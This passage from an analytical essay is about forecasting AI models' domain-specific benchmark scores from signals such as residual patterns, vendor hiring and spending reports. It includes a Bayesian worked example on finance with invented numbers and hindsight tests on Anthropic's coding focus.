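The second step matters because some patterns will appear by chance. If residuals are independent across releases and equally likely to be positive or negative, a domain has a 1 in 8 chance of three positive residuals in a row. Across eight independent domains, the chance that at least one has such a run is 1 − (7/8)^8, or 66 percent. For five in a row, it is still 22 percent. Real residuals aren't fully independent, because successive models often share data and methods, so even a long run is weaker evidence of a deliberate focus than it would be under these assumptions.

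### A worked example with finance hiring

All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab's best model scores 50 percent on a test of finance tasks. A forecaster expects the score a year later to be 62 percent without a special effort on finance and 74 percent with one. Before looking at any signals, the forecaster puts the chance of such an effort at 30 percent. The expected score is then 0.3 × 74 + 0.7 × 62 = 65.6 percent.

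A data vendor that works with the lab now starts hiring many finance experts. The forecaster thinks there is a 60 percent chance of seeing this if the lab is making the effort and a 20 percent chance if it isn't, since other clients could explain the hiring. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 = 56 percent

The expected score rises by only about 3 points, to 68.8 percent. The table shows how the result depends on signal quality.

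| Signal (invented probabilities) | Chance if the lab is training on finance | Chance if it isn't | Probability of a finance effort | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet known | – | – | 30% | 65.6% |
| No heavy hiring | 40% | 80% | 18% | 64.1% |
| Vendor hires heavily, as it does for most professions | 60% | 50% | 34% | 66.1% |
| Vendor hires heavily, mostly in finance | 60% | 20% | 56% | 68.8% |
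| Lab advertises in its own name | 30% | 3% | 81% | 71.7% |

Advertisements in the lab's own name are less common in this example, but they change the forecast most because other explanations are unlikely. Hiring across every profession barely changes it.

The same evidence matters more to a forecast of whether a score will cross a threshold. Suppose the chance of scoring above 70 percent is 65 percent with the finance effort and 15 percent without it. The vendor's hiring then raises the overall chance from 30 to 43 percent, but raises the expected score by only 3 points.

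The most debatable input is the 12-point difference between the two outcomes. If finance skills mostly follow from general progress, the difference might be 2 points, and even proof of a finance effort would change the expected score by less than that. The forecaster also risks counting the same effort twice. Past trends include gains from domain training that labs were already doing, so the 62 percent baseline may already include an average year's work on finance.

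New contractor hiring is unlikely to affect a model due out the following month, because contractors usually work for at least a quarter, and training and releasing a model probably takes another two months or more.

### Testing the signals on Anthropic

Anthropic's focus on coding can be used to test in hindsight whether forecasters could have inferred a lab's training priorities from benchmark scores before spending and revenue reports appeared. Epoch AI's analysis ranked the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that best fit the Claude pattern of strong agentic work and weaker mathematics and vision. The main spending and revenue reports came at least 15 months after that version's release.

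| Date | What became visible | Type of signal |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which already fits the pattern | Scores |
| September 2025 | Reported plan to spend over $1 billion on RL environments | Purchases |
| November 2025 | Claude Code passes $1 billion in annualized revenue | Revenue |
| November 2025 | Epoch AI publishes its analysis of the pattern | Scores |
| January 2026 | Kourabi and Patel describe Anthropic's vendors and priorities | Purchases |
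| June 2026 | Anthropic says Claude writes over 80 percent of its merged code | Internal use |

By the month of the $1 billion report, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5, which scored 28 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Amin's data. A forecaster who waited for news of spending would have missed much of that improvement. Forecasters could instead have noticed Claude's unusual scores and correctly assumed they would persist, since Claude remained better at software engineering than its general ability would suggest, at least through Opus 4.7.

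The scores were available before the analysis, but it isn't clear that anyone could have interpreted them correctly in 2024, because few models had been scored on enough of the same tests. In August 2025, one outside commentator compared the length of tasks Claude could complete with its scores on a homemade reasoning test, and suspected that Anthropic was focusing aggressively on coding. The commentator dated the change to after Claude 3.5 Sonnet rather than before it. Anthropic's job advertisements and launch posts from 2023 and early 2024 would be a fairer way to test whether other signals came first.

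Anthropic's coding is also a case people chose because they already knew how it ended. Two others turned out less neatly.

In mathematics, the signals available around the end of 2025 were misleading. Claude had a known weakness in the subject, and an interviewee in the environment market thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Yet by June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the revised FrontierMath. Outside purchases may be an especially poor guide to training in mathematics because labs can easily make the problems themselves.

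OpenAI and Anthropic were both spending heavily on computer use, and scores rose, as a forecaster tracking that spending would have predicted. But Claude's gains on OSWorld between August 2025 and April 2026 were close to what general progress would have produced, given how strongly it affects scores on that benchmark. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the improvement without knowing about the spending.

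It is too early to tell whether the growing demand for enterprise workflows has made models better at such work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the group's own work tasks. None met the group's standard for an employee, but there is no score from a year earlier to show whether the spending has helped.

These few cases suggest that persistent residuals best predict what a lab's next model will be good at, and that spending reports are more useful for confirming a lab's focus than for discovering it. Neither predicted reversals well.

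### Does all this task-building mean transfer is weak?

Labs pay for copies of office software, tax problems and legal questions, which they would not need if training on a few domains improved everything. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks this spending may be stronger evidence than the Claude pattern in benchmark scores for the contingent view, in which labs must work on each ability separately. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* takes a similar position. It attributes models' weakness in science, for example, to published papers that leave out the failed experiments and discussions behind them.

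Burnham also gives the main reply, that labs could be buying specialized data even if reinforcement learning transfers very well. The costs make this plausible. Spending a full $1 billion a year on such data would equal about 2.5 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $40 billion a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The startup Mechanize estimates that a lab spends around $2,400 on compute for each task it trains on, more than most tasks cost to buy. At those prices, a lab might pay for direct practice even if training in other domains would produce 90 percent of the gain.

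Variety in training tasks may also make transfer possible, as DeepSeek's results with synthetic tool-use tasks suggested. If so, a lab that hoped for general improvement would have good reason to buy tasks in many domains.

Comments from the market are mixed evidence about transfer. One environment founder said that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities, which supports the contingent view. A researcher at a smaller lab wanted tasks that resemble each other and use common skills, which makes sense only if some transfer occurs. The purchases show that labs don't consider transfer complete, but are almost as consistent with a transfer ratio of 0.2 as with one of 0.8. The training experiments are better evidence of the ratio, even though they used small models.

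### Choosing between a general and a domain forecast

A general trend is usually the better starting point for forecasting an average over many benchmarks, or for forecasting a year or more ahead. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier. If a lab's focus put its models a hypothetical 3 points above their general level in one domain, that lead would be equal to about two and a half months of general progress. It would matter a lot to a customer choosing between two models this month, but much less to a forecast for 2028.

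The trend also predicts the best score from any lab better than it predicts the score of one lab's model. If each of four labs independently has a 30 percent chance of working hard on finance, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one of them does. Labs have similar incentives, so their choices aren't independent and the real figure would be lower, but still above 30 percent. Other labs may then copy the result. The data-frontier essay argues that no lab can stay ahead for long once it sells access to a model, because rivals can train on the model's answers. But some choose not to. Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without using other companies' models this way.

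Forecasting each domain separately is worth the effort when the question concerns one lab's next release or a subject far from mathematics and coding. It also helps where grading is difficult, as with judging research proposals, or where text is scarce, as with low-resource languages. General progress may bring little improvement in these domains, so forecasters should give more weight to signs that a lab has found a way to grade the work or collect the data than to another good coding score.

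Both methods rely on public models. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before announcing it, so a trend fitted to release dates was at least six weeks out of date. The data-frontier essay describes labs training large models that they never sell and using their answers to train smaller ones. A sudden improvement in a public model may therefore reflect domain training done much earlier on a model nobody outside the lab has tested.

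Labs can hide their training more easily in some domains than in others. A lab that sells office agents has to advertise what they can do. It gains much less by revealing how well an internal model conducts AI research, and its own staff can build the training tasks for that work, without vendors or job advertisements that mention it. Forecasts of how well models will do AI research should therefore have wider error ranges than forecasts for office work, and a lack of public signals should be treated as very weak evidence that a lab isn't training for it.
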